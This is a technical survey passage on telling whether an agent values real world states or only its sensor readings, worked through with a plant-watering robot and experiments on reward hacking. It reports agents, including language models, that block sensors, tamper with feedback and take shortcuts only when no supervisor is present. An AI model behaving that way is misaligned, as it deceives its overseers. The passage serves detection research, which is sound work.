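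For the plant robot, the equations 0.9 r(green) + 0.1 r(brown) = 1 and 0.1 r(green) + 0.9 r(brown) = 0 give r(green) = 1.125 and r(brown) = −0.125. Watering then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 before its cost, the same as under the wet-soil reward. Every policy has the same expected return under this image reward as under a reward of 1 for wet soil.

The two images differ in reward by 1.25 instead of 1 to make up for the camera's errors. For the same reason, inverse reinforcement learning on the robot without a filter gave a range for a green image whose ends were both 1.25 times those for wet soil. If the camera is right with probability p, the difference must be 1/(2p − 1), which is 5 when p is 0.6. If p is 0.5, both columns are the same, and no reward on images can favour wet soil.

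The filter adds two states:

| State | Green | Brown | Reward to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, no filter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dry, no filter | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wet, filter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry, filter | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same image, so any r(o) assigns both states the same reward. The wet-soil reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so no observation-based reward matches it.

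In this case, the robot's behaviour can separate the hypotheses. Let d be r(green) − r(brown). After a brown first image, and omitting the r(brown) term common to all three actions, doing nothing is worth 0.18d, watering is worth 0.9d − 0.2 and using the filter is worth d − 0.1. The filter beats watering if d is above −1, and doing nothing beats it if d is −1 or less. So if a robot that plans correctly waters after a brown image when the filter is available, no reward on the second image can explain its choice.

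The column-space condition can fail even when both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Suppose a wide-angle camera shows the filter's edge but not the soil behind it. The wet-soil reward is still outside the column space. Yet an observation reward of 1.125 for plain green, −0.125 for plain brown and 0 for green with a visible edge makes the robot water after seeing brown and leave the filter alone, as it would if it valued wet soil. A better camera makes tampering less attractive to a robot with a suitable observation reward, which makes its goal harder to identify.

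### Rewards on predicted observations

A broader kind of observation-based reward could depend on everything the agent can predict about its future observations. Predictive state representations (PSRs) express these predictions by replacing the hidden state with the probabilities of "tests". A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of making those observations if the agent takes those actions. A PSR predicts observations exactly as well as the corresponding POMDP.

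Baisero and Amato identify which rewards this translation preserves. For each test, they list its probability from every hidden state, and they use a largest set of linearly independent lists as the columns of a matrix U. A linear reward on predictions can reproduce a POMDP's reward if and only if, for every action, the rewards across states lie in the column space of U. This is the same condition as for single images, except that U can also have columns for longer tests.

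The paper's main example is a corridor of five cells. An agent earns a reward of 1 for loading at one end when empty and 1 for unloading at the other end when loaded. It sees only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. The POMDP has ten states, but U has only five independent columns, because carrying a load never affects what the agent will see. The closest linear reward on predictions gives 0.5 at each end whether the agent is loaded or not. The best policy then changes from going back and forth to walking to one end and staying there.

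The same thing happens in the plant example if the filter is permanent and the robot has no other sensor. Wet and dry soil then lead to identical predictions about every future image. If the robot could still read the soil probe, the test "read the probe and find wet" would distinguish wet soil from dry, and a reward defined on predictions could express wetness even if the robot never read the probe.

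A history reward does not have this problem, because the agent in the corridor can remember that it has just visited the loading end, even though the visit does not affect what it will see next. Baisero and Amato found that a non-trivial number of POMDPs in a well-known public collection fail their condition. They fix this by adding expected rewards to the model's predictions, so that the reward no longer has to come from predicted observations alone.

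### The sensor as part of the state

Any observation reward can be rewritten as a world-state reward if the state includes the observations the reward depends on. If the plant robot's state consists of the soil, the lens and the latest image, a reward for green images is a function of that state that ignores the soil and the lens. The image can be included in the state because it is a pattern of charge on a camera chip, and so is part of the world just as the water in the pot is.

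The POMDP model allows this. Kaelbling and colleagues similarly enlarge the state to fit the standard model when sensor readings depend on the previous state. The averaged reward r̄(s, a) from the first section also turned an observation reward into a reward on states, but its values were correct for only one camera. A reward on the image as part of the state stays correct when the camera changes.

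An observer therefore cannot tell from the mathematical form of a reward whether a goal is about appearances, and has to ask which variables the agent values and whether it still values them in the same way when the sensor changes. The image robot with rewards of 1.125 and −0.125 is a good test case because, without a filter, it matches the wet-soil robot perfectly. With a camera that is right only 60 per cent of the time, the wet-soil robot waters after either image, while the image robot never waters, because watering then raises the chance of a green image too little to offset the penalty for watering.

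### What a second environment can reveal

A new camera gives the observer a second environment to watch the agent in. There are general results on how much a second environment can reveal, but nearly all of them concern agents that see the state. Even then, one environment leaves a great deal open. For any function Φ of the state, called a potential, the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

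leads to the same behaviour as r. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

Suppose a plant robot sees the soil, works day after day with a discount factor of 0.9, and the soil stays wet once watered. Let Φ be 1 for wet soil and 0 for dry. The shaped reward subtracts 0.9 on the day the robot waters and adds 0.1 on every wet day afterwards. On the day of watering, the discounted sum of those later additions is 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so they cancel the subtraction. The robot therefore makes the same choices as before, though someone reading the shaped reward might think that it dislikes watering.

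*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) quantifies this ambiguity for Boltzmann-rational agents, which maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n correspond to the values of the states, which the observer can choose freely. For each choice of values, exactly one reward produces the observed policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and restates it as the rule that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term.

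A second environment can remove this freedom. If the daily robot's discount factor fell to 0.5, the later additions would be worth only 0.1 when it waters. They would no longer cancel the penalty of 0.9, so a robot with the shaped reward would become more reluctant to water than one with the original reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same states, actions and reward determine the reward up to an added constant if their discount factors or transitions differ enough. Under the condition given in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward.

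The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are barely different enough, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. A deadline can partly replace a second environment, because an agent near the end has less future to plan for. If the final reward is known and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to all the states, the way the policy changes over time determines a reward function that does not itself change over time, again up to an added constant.

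Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang cites a study of bus maintenance whose model included the cost of replacing the engine. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the observer recovers a shaped version of the true reward, which fits the recorded behaviour but may mispredict what the agent does elsewhere.

An observer who can choose the environments can learn more about the reward. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that behaviour in suitable environments determines a reward on states up to its scale and an added constant, even without the bonus for varied behaviour. If the state consists of soil, lens and image, this would be enough to tell whether the reward depends on the soil or the image.

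But the plant robot doesn't see the soil. We could treat its belief about the soil as the state, since the robot has access to that belief, but then the observer would have to know it too, and beliefs can take infinitely many values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to general ones. This removes part of the obstacle, but the paper still assumes that the agent sees its state.

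### The same behaviour from different planners

These theorems also assume we know how the agent turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped this assumption and treated behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward. Many pairs of planner and reward can then explain the same policy. A planner that always picks the best action for R behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for −R, and a planner that follows a fixed rule regardless of the reward is compatible with every reward. They argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one.

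For the plant robot, a plausible pair is more troubling than the absurd ones. A robot that values green images but never considers using the filter will water the plant after seeing a brown image, even with the filter beside it. Testing in more environments does not help if the planner overlooks the filter in all of them. The earlier conclusion that watering rules out every reward on the second image therefore depends on knowing that the robot considered the filter.

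### When the ambiguity matters

An observer may not need to identify the reward completely. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for the set of rewards that fit the available evidence. New evidence can only shrink this set. They credit Skalse and colleagues with the idea of asking whether all the rewards in the set are equivalent for the intended use. Wet soil and the matching image reward are equivalent for predicting what the robot will do without a filter, but not for predicting what it will do with one.

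Lazzati and Metelli also measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards in the set. Suppose someone has watched the plant robot operate without a filter and wants to program a second robot to serve the same goal in a house that has a filter. The table shows how far three policies fall short of the best possible average reward under each candidate goal.

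| Policy for the second robot | Loss if the goal is wet soil | Loss if the goal is green images |
|---|---|---|
| Water after brown, do nothing after green | 0 | 0.175 |
| Fit the filter after either image | 0.45 | 0 |
| Water after brown, fit the filter after green | 0.05 | 0.1125 |

The last policy has the smallest worst-case loss of any that doesn't randomise, although a robot with either goal would never choose it. The method limits the damage from not knowing the goal, but it gives no evidence about which goal is right. It also offers this protection only if the right goal is in the set of candidates.

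Learning a slightly wrong reward can do much more harm than this example suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers what happens when a person wants something as a means and a learner infers that they want it for its own sake. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, she might welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that thinks she likes the taste of vegetables will just cook more of them.

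Their main example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. It can pass from there to a middle state with reward −1 and then to a final state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. The agent can also stay in the middle state indefinitely. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for the middle state. Staying there appears to earn M/20 at every step, which is more than the agent would average by visiting the final state occasionally. The agent therefore stays in the middle state, where its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

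A common method of reward learning can produce this error. People often judge a short stretch of behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead, but the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward, up to a constant. In their example, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is large enough. The theorem covers a very simple environment, and they leave a general version to future work. Still, a plant owner who always prefers wet soil to dry could teach a robot to value wet soil itself, when the owner wants a healthy plant.

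### Predicting choices in a new setting

An observer might try to predict what the agent will do without identifying its reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this is possible. They assume that the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watched the agent. They also assume at first that the observer can see the quantity the agent maximises. The observer still doesn't know how the agent thinks the world would respond to a change.

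A medical AI that chooses between two treatments illustrates the problem. In the observed setting, the first treatment succeeds in 40 per cent of cases and the second in 60 per cent. The AI then has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One model that fits all the data gives success rates of 20 and 80 per cent for these patients, so an AI with that model chooses the second treatment. Another model fits equally well but gives 80 and 40 per cent, so an AI with that one chooses the first. The AI's past choices cannot show which model it has.

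Sometimes the data do rule out a decision. The agent's estimate of how much better decision d is than decision d* must be at least

P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) − 1

where z is the value that the change imposes, and the probabilities come from the observed setting. The formula applies when the agent has no other information about the case. In the medical example, it gives −0.4 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so neither treatment is out of the question. But suppose that z already occurred in 90 per cent of cases, with success in 80 per cent of all cases under d and in 30 per cent under d*. The bound is then 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, and the agent cannot prefer d*. If the agent knows only that something about a variable will change, and not how, no decision can be ruled out.

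The plant robot poses a harder problem, because the observer does not know whether it maximises wet soil or something that usually accompanies it. In Bellot and colleagues' analysis of this case, behaviour puts no limit on what the agent will do in the new setting without an assumption linking the measured goal to the agent's real one. If the agent's goal is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measured goal is met, the bounds in the medical example widen only from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. The plant's camera provides an equally strong link, since wet soil looks green 90 per cent of the time. The bounds narrow if the observer has also watched the agent in settings where someone had fixed some of the relevant variables.

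## Experiments that break the link between state and sensor

Past behaviour only loosely predicts what an agent will do in a new setting, so it is usually better to create the new setting and watch. Two kinds of experiment can help show whether the robot's reward depends on the soil or on the camera image. The experimenter can offer the robot an action that improves the image without wetting the soil, such as fitting the filter, or can change the camera and tell the robot about the change.

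The first kind needs an action that sets the observation directly, like the one in Africa and Ting's proof, and one of the candidate rewards has to make that action attractive. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. The experimenter can therefore learn something from the robot leaving the filter alone only if a robot that values green images could use the filter and would increase its observed reward by doing so.

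### How much one choice reveals

Suppose the robot knows from the soil probe that the soil is dry. It is Boltzmann-rational with a constant of 5, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to 5 times the action's value. If it values wet soil, watering is worth 0.8, doing nothing 0 and fitting the filter −0.1. If it values green images, watering is worth 0.7, doing nothing 0.1 and fitting the filter 0.9.

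Without a filter, the robot waters with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.982 under the wet-soil reward and e³·⁵ / (e³·⁵ + e⁰·⁵) = 0.953 under the green-image reward. The ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is 1.03, so an observer who started with even odds and saw the robot water would be only 51 per cent sure that it values wet soil. The table compares this with three other set-ups.

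| Set-up | Chance of watering, wet-soil reward | Chance of watering, green-image reward | Likelihood ratio if it waters | Probability of wet-soil reward, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.982 | 0.953 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Filter at a cost of 0.1 | 0.971 | 0.265 | 3.7 | 79% |
| Filter at a cost of 0.4 | 0.980 | 0.604 | 1.6 | 62% |
| No filter, camera with reversed colours | 0.982 | 0.007 | 147 | 99% |

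Declining to tamper is weak evidence when tampering carries a large penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, the filter is worth 0.6 to a robot that values green images, while watering is worth 0.7, so that robot would usually water. Even removing the penalty would raise the ratio only to 5.3, because a robot this error-prone would still water 18 per cent of the time.

Tampering is much stronger evidence than declining to tamper. If the robot fits the filter at a penalty of 0.1, the ratio is 67 to 1 in favour of green images. At a penalty of 0.4 it is 151 to 1, because a robot that values wet soil would be even less likely to accept the larger penalty for no benefit. A robot that values green images will rarely fit the filter when the penalty is high, but fitting it is then very strong evidence that the robot values them.

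The reversed camera does better because either choice is informative. It shows dry soil as green with probability 0.9 and wet soil as green with probability 0.1, so a robot that values green images should leave dry soil alone. Watering favors the wet-soil reward by 147 to 1, and doing nothing favors the green-image reward by 55 to 1. The robot has to understand the new camera, though, because if it hasn't noticed the change, it will probably water under either reward.

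### Tomatoes under a bucket

Researchers have built several environments in which an agent can interfere with a sensor or a reward signal. The three best-known examples date from 2015 to 2020. Of these, the tomato garden described earlier, an idea Leike and colleagues credit to Toby Ord, is the closest to the plant robot. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in the garden. They ran each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

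The bucket was there throughout training, and the reward counted tomatoes that looked watered, so any successful learner would end up under the bucket. The experiment shows that these algorithms can discover a sensor exploit and settle on it. It is weaker evidence about the trained agents' goals, because training could have reinforced the habit of walking to that tile. Leike and colleagues also ask how the agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every tomato at once. An agent that valued watered tomatoes but mistook the bucket for a sprinkler would behave the same way.

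Çağatan and Zhao gave the language models they tested in this garden even less information. The prompts described the grid, the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal, the reward or what any tile did. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 in observed reward and 3.64 in hidden reward, a gap that could arise if it moved onto the bucket without having learned what it was. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, so it gained nothing from the bucket, but it may never have learned what the bucket did.

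In a boat-racing task from the same collection, telling the Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from not knowing the goal. But another model scored 48.42 without any instructions, so not knowing the goal doesn't fully explain Qwen's failure.

A better version of the garden experiment would train the agent without a bucket, show it that the bucket changes only what it sees, and then let it choose whether to use the bucket.

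### A block in front of the camera

In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy problem in which a robot on a 5 × 7 grid should push exactly one of six blocks into a hole. An overseer's camera points along the bottom row and ends the run when it detects a block going in. If the robot first obstructs the camera's view with one block, it can push in several others and collect more reward.

*DQN agent in toy control problem*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, describes an implementation that the page's author drafted and the programmer FeepingCreature rewrote. The agent was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action. It seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to put a block in the bottom row first by 30,000 actions. The author cautions that "it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking". The page gives no figures for how often the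 agent blocked the camera.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a successor called Camera Dropbox in *MONA*. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later reproduction, describes a 4 × 4 board with a 50-step limit. Even a full-length run loses only 0.5 in step penalties, so the reward for a second box far outweighs the penalty for the extra steps needed to block the camera.

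Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. When it looked only one step ahead, with an extra reward for moves that an overseer judged useful, it pushed in one box and left the camera alone. When it looked further ahead, it blocked the camera and collected the reward twice. In the reproduction, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this exploit in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with none under the short-sighted method. Changing the horizon is useful because it shows that the agent blocks the camera for the sake of later reward.

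However, neither version distinguishes an observation reward from a world-state reward. The agent sees the whole board, and the camera belongs to the overseer. The agent is rewarded for boxes that actually go into the hole, so an agent that cared only about the boxes' true positions would also block the camera. To separate the two hypotheses, the reward would have to count boxes that only appear to be in the hole.

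### Rewards stored in movable objects

A standard simulator sends the agent its reward through a channel the agent cannot tamper with. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues removed that protection in *REALab* (2020). In their simulated 3D rooms, the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. The experiments appear in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which explains that moving one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, while moving the other corrupts it for all later steps.

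In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The experimenters compared three agents that received different kinds of feedback through the blocks:

- One agent received the change in its score as a reward. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.
- Another received the action that a skilled demonstrator would take, and learned to imitate it. It collected apples and ignored the blocks, although it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.
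- The last received a rating of each action and tried to maximise the next rating. It collected apples until one happened to bring it next to a block, and then it picked the block up.

The layout of a test can determine the result. If the blocks had been far from every apple, an observer might have concluded that the agent that maximised its next rating did not tamper.

Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads from them. They recommend reporting this difference alongside the true score and comparing both with a baseline agent's, because an agent can knock a block by accident and a low score may only mean that the agent navigates poorly. They admit having no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the feedback mechanism working.

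### Training with and without the shortcut

Newer experiments address part of this problem by training matching agents with and without the opportunity to tamper. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) does this for homeostatic rewards, which depend on keeping some internal quantity at a satisfactory level. Agents solved the DoorKey task with 71 of 80 random seeds when they had no tampering action, but with only 2 of the same 80 when they had one. In a harder task, the count fell from 20 out of 20 to zero, although the researchers had expected 6 agents to succeed. The high success rates without the action rule out the explanation that the agents couldn't learn the tasks.

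A small penalty for tampering made little difference. Agents penalized 0.01 for each use of the tampering action solved 3 of 20 seeds, compared with 20 of 20 for agents without the action.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 20 solved seeds to 4, when agents had a free action that could exploit their reward. Late in training, these agents used the action on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing at random. An observer who counted only tampering actions might have concluded that the agents avoided them. How often an agent has to tamper depends on how long the effect lasts, and the plant robot, for example, needs to fit its filter only once.

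In all these experiments, the agents could tamper while they were learning, so the results show what training produces when tampering is rewarded. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) begins with data in which tampering is very unlikely. In one simulation, a running robot has a speed sensor that reads too high near the ground. If the robot's front end drops low enough while it is running fast, it receives a bonus for every millimetre. Random movements rarely meet both conditions, so the initial data contain almost no information about the fault. The researchers measure performance as the reward without the bonus.

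*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes detection easier by planting a shortcut so that a program can reliably check whether an agent used it. The check does not show why an agent did not use the shortcut.

### Why a robot might leave the filter alone

The plant robot's likelihood ratio of 3.7 depends on the assumption that a robot that values green images knows about the filter and plans with it in mind. If there is instead a 50 per cent chance that such a robot overlooks the filter, watering once gives a ratio of only 1.6. Ten independent choices to water would give a ratio above 400,000 if such a robot always considered the filter, but only 2.4 if there is a 50 per cent chance that it always overlooks it.

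The experimenter therefore has to check before the test that the robot knows what the filter does. To do this, the experimenter could fit the filter, let the robot see the green image and the dry probe reading, and then take the filter off. The robot should then predict both the image and the soil correctly for each action. A correct image prediction rules out a robot that has overlooked the filter, and a correct soil prediction rules out one that thinks the filter waters the plant.

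The robot may know about the filter but be too clumsy to fit it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to choose. Suppose a robot that values green images fits the filter successfully with probability f and loses 0.1 on every attempt, including failed ones. Trying is then worth f − 0.1 on average and watering is worth 0.7, so the robot should water if f is below 0.8. The experimenter can check for this by setting a separate task in which fitting the filter is the intended job and counting how often the robot succeeds.

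A trained robot may also be following a habit, such as watering whenever the image is brown, without planning. To test for this, the experimenter can show the robot a brown image and then let it read the probe, which shows that the soil is wet. With no filter available, doing nothing is the better choice under both candidate rewards, and a planning robot with either reward waters with probability 0.27. A robot with the habit waters every time, while a planning robot would water three times in a row with a probability of only about 0.02.

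The same check works for an agent that has learned to tamper. Once the experimenter shows the agent that the bucket no longer changes its view, an agent that uses the bucket to see watered tomatoes should stop going to it, while an agent acting out of habit will keep going back for a while.

Finally, the robot may recognise the test. If it expects punishment for using the filter, its expected loss from using the filter rises. A one-in-ten chance of losing 3 adds 0.3, which raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.4 and cuts the likelihood ratio from 3.7 to 1.6. Leike and colleagues mention random inspections as a way to keep an agent behaving well. This may help with safety, but it makes the agent's good behaviour less informative about its goal.

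The "absent supervisor" environment in AI Safety Gridworlds tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. A supervisor is present in half the runs, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Taking a shortcut reduces the agent's reward by 30 if the supervisor is present, but the hidden score subtracts this penalty in either case. A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

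Average scores can hide this difference. In Çağatan and Zhao's version, GPT-5-mini scored about 28 in observed reward and 13 in hidden reward, and took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. After training on the task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 40 and 25. The gap is about 15 for both models because the hidden score adds a penalty of 30 in the half of the runs without a supervisor. But an observed score of 40 is close to the maximum, and a model could hardly reach it if it also took the shortcut under supervision, so the trained model had probably learned to behave differently when the supervisor was there.

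For the plant robot, the corresponding control would vary the signs of a test separately from the filter. The experimenter could offer the filter in some runs that look like ordinary working days and in others with people and measuring equipment in the room. If the robot uses the filter only on ordinary days, its restraint in the laboratory is not evidence that it values wet soil. If it never uses the filter, it may still have noticed some sign of a test that the experimenter failed to vary.

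### One state seen through several sensors

Another approach keeps the state the same and changes how it looks. Farquhar and colleagues used a related method on a language model that assessed loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original, the conventionally trained model's decisions became much less accurate. Nationality was still affecting the decisions, even though the rewritten texts did not mention it.

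With the plant robot, it matters which sensor the experimenter changes. Suppose the robot learns that the soil is dry from a brown image one day, from the probe the next, and from the pot's low weight on a third. If it waters each time, it can evidently recognise dry soil from several cues. But a robot that values green images also needs this ability, because it has to wet the soil to get a green image when no filter is available. It would water with probability 0.953 regardless of which cue showed that the soil was dry.

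The experimenter therefore has to change how the soil will look after the robot acts. If the second image came from a broken camera that was right only half the time, a robot that values green images would water with probability 0.27, and with the reversed camera it would almost never water. A robot that values wet soil waters with probability 0.982 in every case. If the robot waters with every camera, a goal defined by image colour would have to be green with the ordinary camera, brown with the reversed one and either colour with the broken one, whereas "wet soil" describes its goal with all three.

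Philosophers of mind face a similar problem about what mental states represent. When a frog snaps at a fly, the state that triggers the snap might represent the fly or only a small dark shape on the frog's retina. In his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*, Fred Dretske argued that an animal's state is easier to interpret as representing the distant object if several different stimuli can produce it. One objection is that the state might instead represent a list of those stimuli, "this one or that one". Dretske replied that if the animal can keep learning new cues for the same object, there is no fixed list for the state to represent.

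For the robot, his reply suggests a test with a sensor that was not part of training. The experimenter could tell the robot that the next image will come from a thermal camera, on which wet soil looks blue, and see whether it still waters. A goal made up of training images would give it no reason to water. A reward on histories that the robot recalculates for each new sensor would still give it a reason, but as the previous section showed, that reward amounts to the expected wetness of the soil.

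The sensors should also respond to the soil in different ways. Two cameras both detect surface colour, so a robot that wanted dark soil would satisfy both by pouring ink on it. A camera, a scale and a moisture probe respond to different effects of water, and what they have in common is the wetness of the soil. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) similarly uses several measurements that depend on one underlying fact, and notes that this can provide stronger evidence of tampering. If the robot fits the filter, for example, the image turns green but the scale still shows a light pot.

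However, more sensors can make the robot's goal harder to infer. Suppose the robot values the proportion of its sensors that indicate wet soil. Each sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, and faking one carries a penalty of 0.1. With four sensors, faking them all is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while watering is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The robot would do best to water the plant, just as it would if it valued wet soil. An experimenter who wants to learn the robot's goal should therefore vary the sensors one at a time and keep the penalty for faking each one small.

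## Seeking and avoiding information that can guide action

The information the robot seeks can also be evidence about its goal. If the robot gives something up to read the soil probe before acting, its goal may concern the soil itself. The probe would also be useful if the goal were to get green images, because wet soil usually looks green.

### What reading the probe is worth

The value of information is how much an agent's expected reward rises if it learns something before it acts. If the agent is about to learn x, the value is

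VOI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[R | a, x] − maxₐ E[R | a]

In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each possible x, while in the second it has to pick one action for all of them. The agent should pay for the information if the price is below the difference between the two terms.

Suppose the robot has not seen an image yet, so wet and dry soil are equally likely. If it values wet soil and cannot read the probe, its best action is to water, which is worth 0.8. If it reads the probe first, it does nothing when the soil is wet, which is worth 1, and waters when the soil is dry, which is worth 0.8. The average is 0.9, so reading the probe adds 0.1.

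| Reward | Filter available | Best without the probe | Best with the probe | Value of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet soil | No | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Green image | No | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Wet soil | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Green image | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without the filter, both robots benefit from reading the probe in the same way. Half the time it shows that the soil is already wet, which saves them the 0.2 penalty for watering. With the filter, the robot that values green images can get 0.9 whether the soil is wet or dry, and reading the probe cannot improve on that. Whether a robot reads the probe therefore distinguishes the hypotheses only when the robot can get a green image regardless of the soil's condition.

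The penalty for fitting the filter also has to be small. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the robot that values green images would rather leave wet soil alone than fit the filter, and the reading would be worth 0.05 to it. With a penalty of 0.3 or more, the reading would be worth 0.1 again.

Price alone cannot reliably distinguish the two robots, because the value of the reading depends on the scale of the rewards. After a green first image and with no filter, the reading is worth 0.08 under the wet-soil reward and 0.06 under the green-image reward, so at a price of 0.07 only the first robot should buy it. But if the two images differ in reward by 1.25, as in the image reward that matches wet soil exactly, the reading is worth 0.08 under both rewards.

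The amount of reward a robot will give up for information is also a poor measure of how much it values the outcome. If wet soil were worth 20 instead of 1, the robot would still give up no more than 0.1 to use the probe when wet and dry soil are equally likely, because it can water without checking and be certain that the soil ends up wet.

Even with the filter available, a single decision to read the probe is weak evidence about the reward of a robot that makes mistakes. Suppose reading the probe reduces the robot's reward by 0.05 and the robot is Boltzmann-rational with a constant of 5, as in the earlier experiments. If it expects to act well afterwards, it reads the probe with probability 0.56 under the wet-soil reward and 0.44 under the green-image reward, a likelihood ratio of only 1.28. Its next action is stronger evidence. If the probe shows dry soil and the robot waters, that choice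 alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.7, as calculated earlier.

### Choosing where to look

The robot may also have to choose which fact to learn. Suppose it looks after two plants and can take one image before deciding whether to water plant B. It knows that plant A is wet and that plant B is wet with probability 0.5.

If the robot values wet soil and does not look at B, it waters B, which is worth 0.8. If it looks, half the time it sees a brown image and waters B, which is worth 0.8, and half the time it sees a green image and leaves B alone, which is worth 0.9. Looking at B is therefore worth 0.05, and looking at A is worth nothing because it cannot change what the robot does.

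A robot that scores images rather than the state of the world expects a score of 0.9 from looking at A and 0.5 from looking at B, so it looks at A. Like the filter, this makes a green image likely whatever the state of B. But the robot has not tampered with anything, and its image of A is as accurate as any other.

Looking away from possible bad news is thus evidence for the observation reward, but the evidence here is weak. With the same Boltzmann constant, looking at B favours the wet-soil reward by 4.7 to 1, while looking at A favours the green-image reward by only 2 to 1. A robot that values wet soil loses only 0.05 by looking at A, so it will often make that mistake. If the penalty for watering were 0.5, looking at B would be worth 0.2, because the robot would have more to lose by watering a wet plant. Looking at A would then favour the green-image reward by 3.3 to 1.

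The experimenter has to check that the robot knows it can still water B. If it thinks the tap is dry, it has no reason to look at B under either reward.

### Inferring preferences from the tests an agent buys

*Inverse active sensing* turns such reasoning into a general method. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, consider an agent that chooses which tests to run, when to stop testing and what to conclude. Their main illustration is a doctor who has to diagnose a disease before it causes complications. If θ is the true disease, the doctor's loss is the sum of three parts:

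- a penalty a(θ) if the diagnosis is wrong;
- a penalty b(θ) if the complication comes before the diagnosis;
- the price of each test, multiplied by a weight for how much the doctor minds using that test.

The chance of a complication can depend on both the disease and the test, since a more informative test may be more invasive. Time without a complication is therefore evidence about the disease. If one disease usually causes complications early, each day without one makes that disease less likely. The best next test balances the information it should provide against the risk that a complication occurs first.

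The observer infers the weights from the doctor's choices, using the same kind of Bayesian calculation as in the food-truck model. Each candidate is now a set of weights, and a Boltzmann-rational doctor favours the tests and diagnoses with the lowest expected loss. The result is a probability distribution over the possible weights, and its spread shows how uncertain the weights remain given the record.

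In one simulation, an agent tested a patient before surgery for an illness that could complicate the operation. The agent gave a weight of 0.75 to missing such an illness and 0.25 to wrongly suspecting one. The method's best estimate from 300 simulated cases was close to these weights. In another simulation, the method detected that one hospital in a network favoured one of two tests for the same disease, while the others did not.

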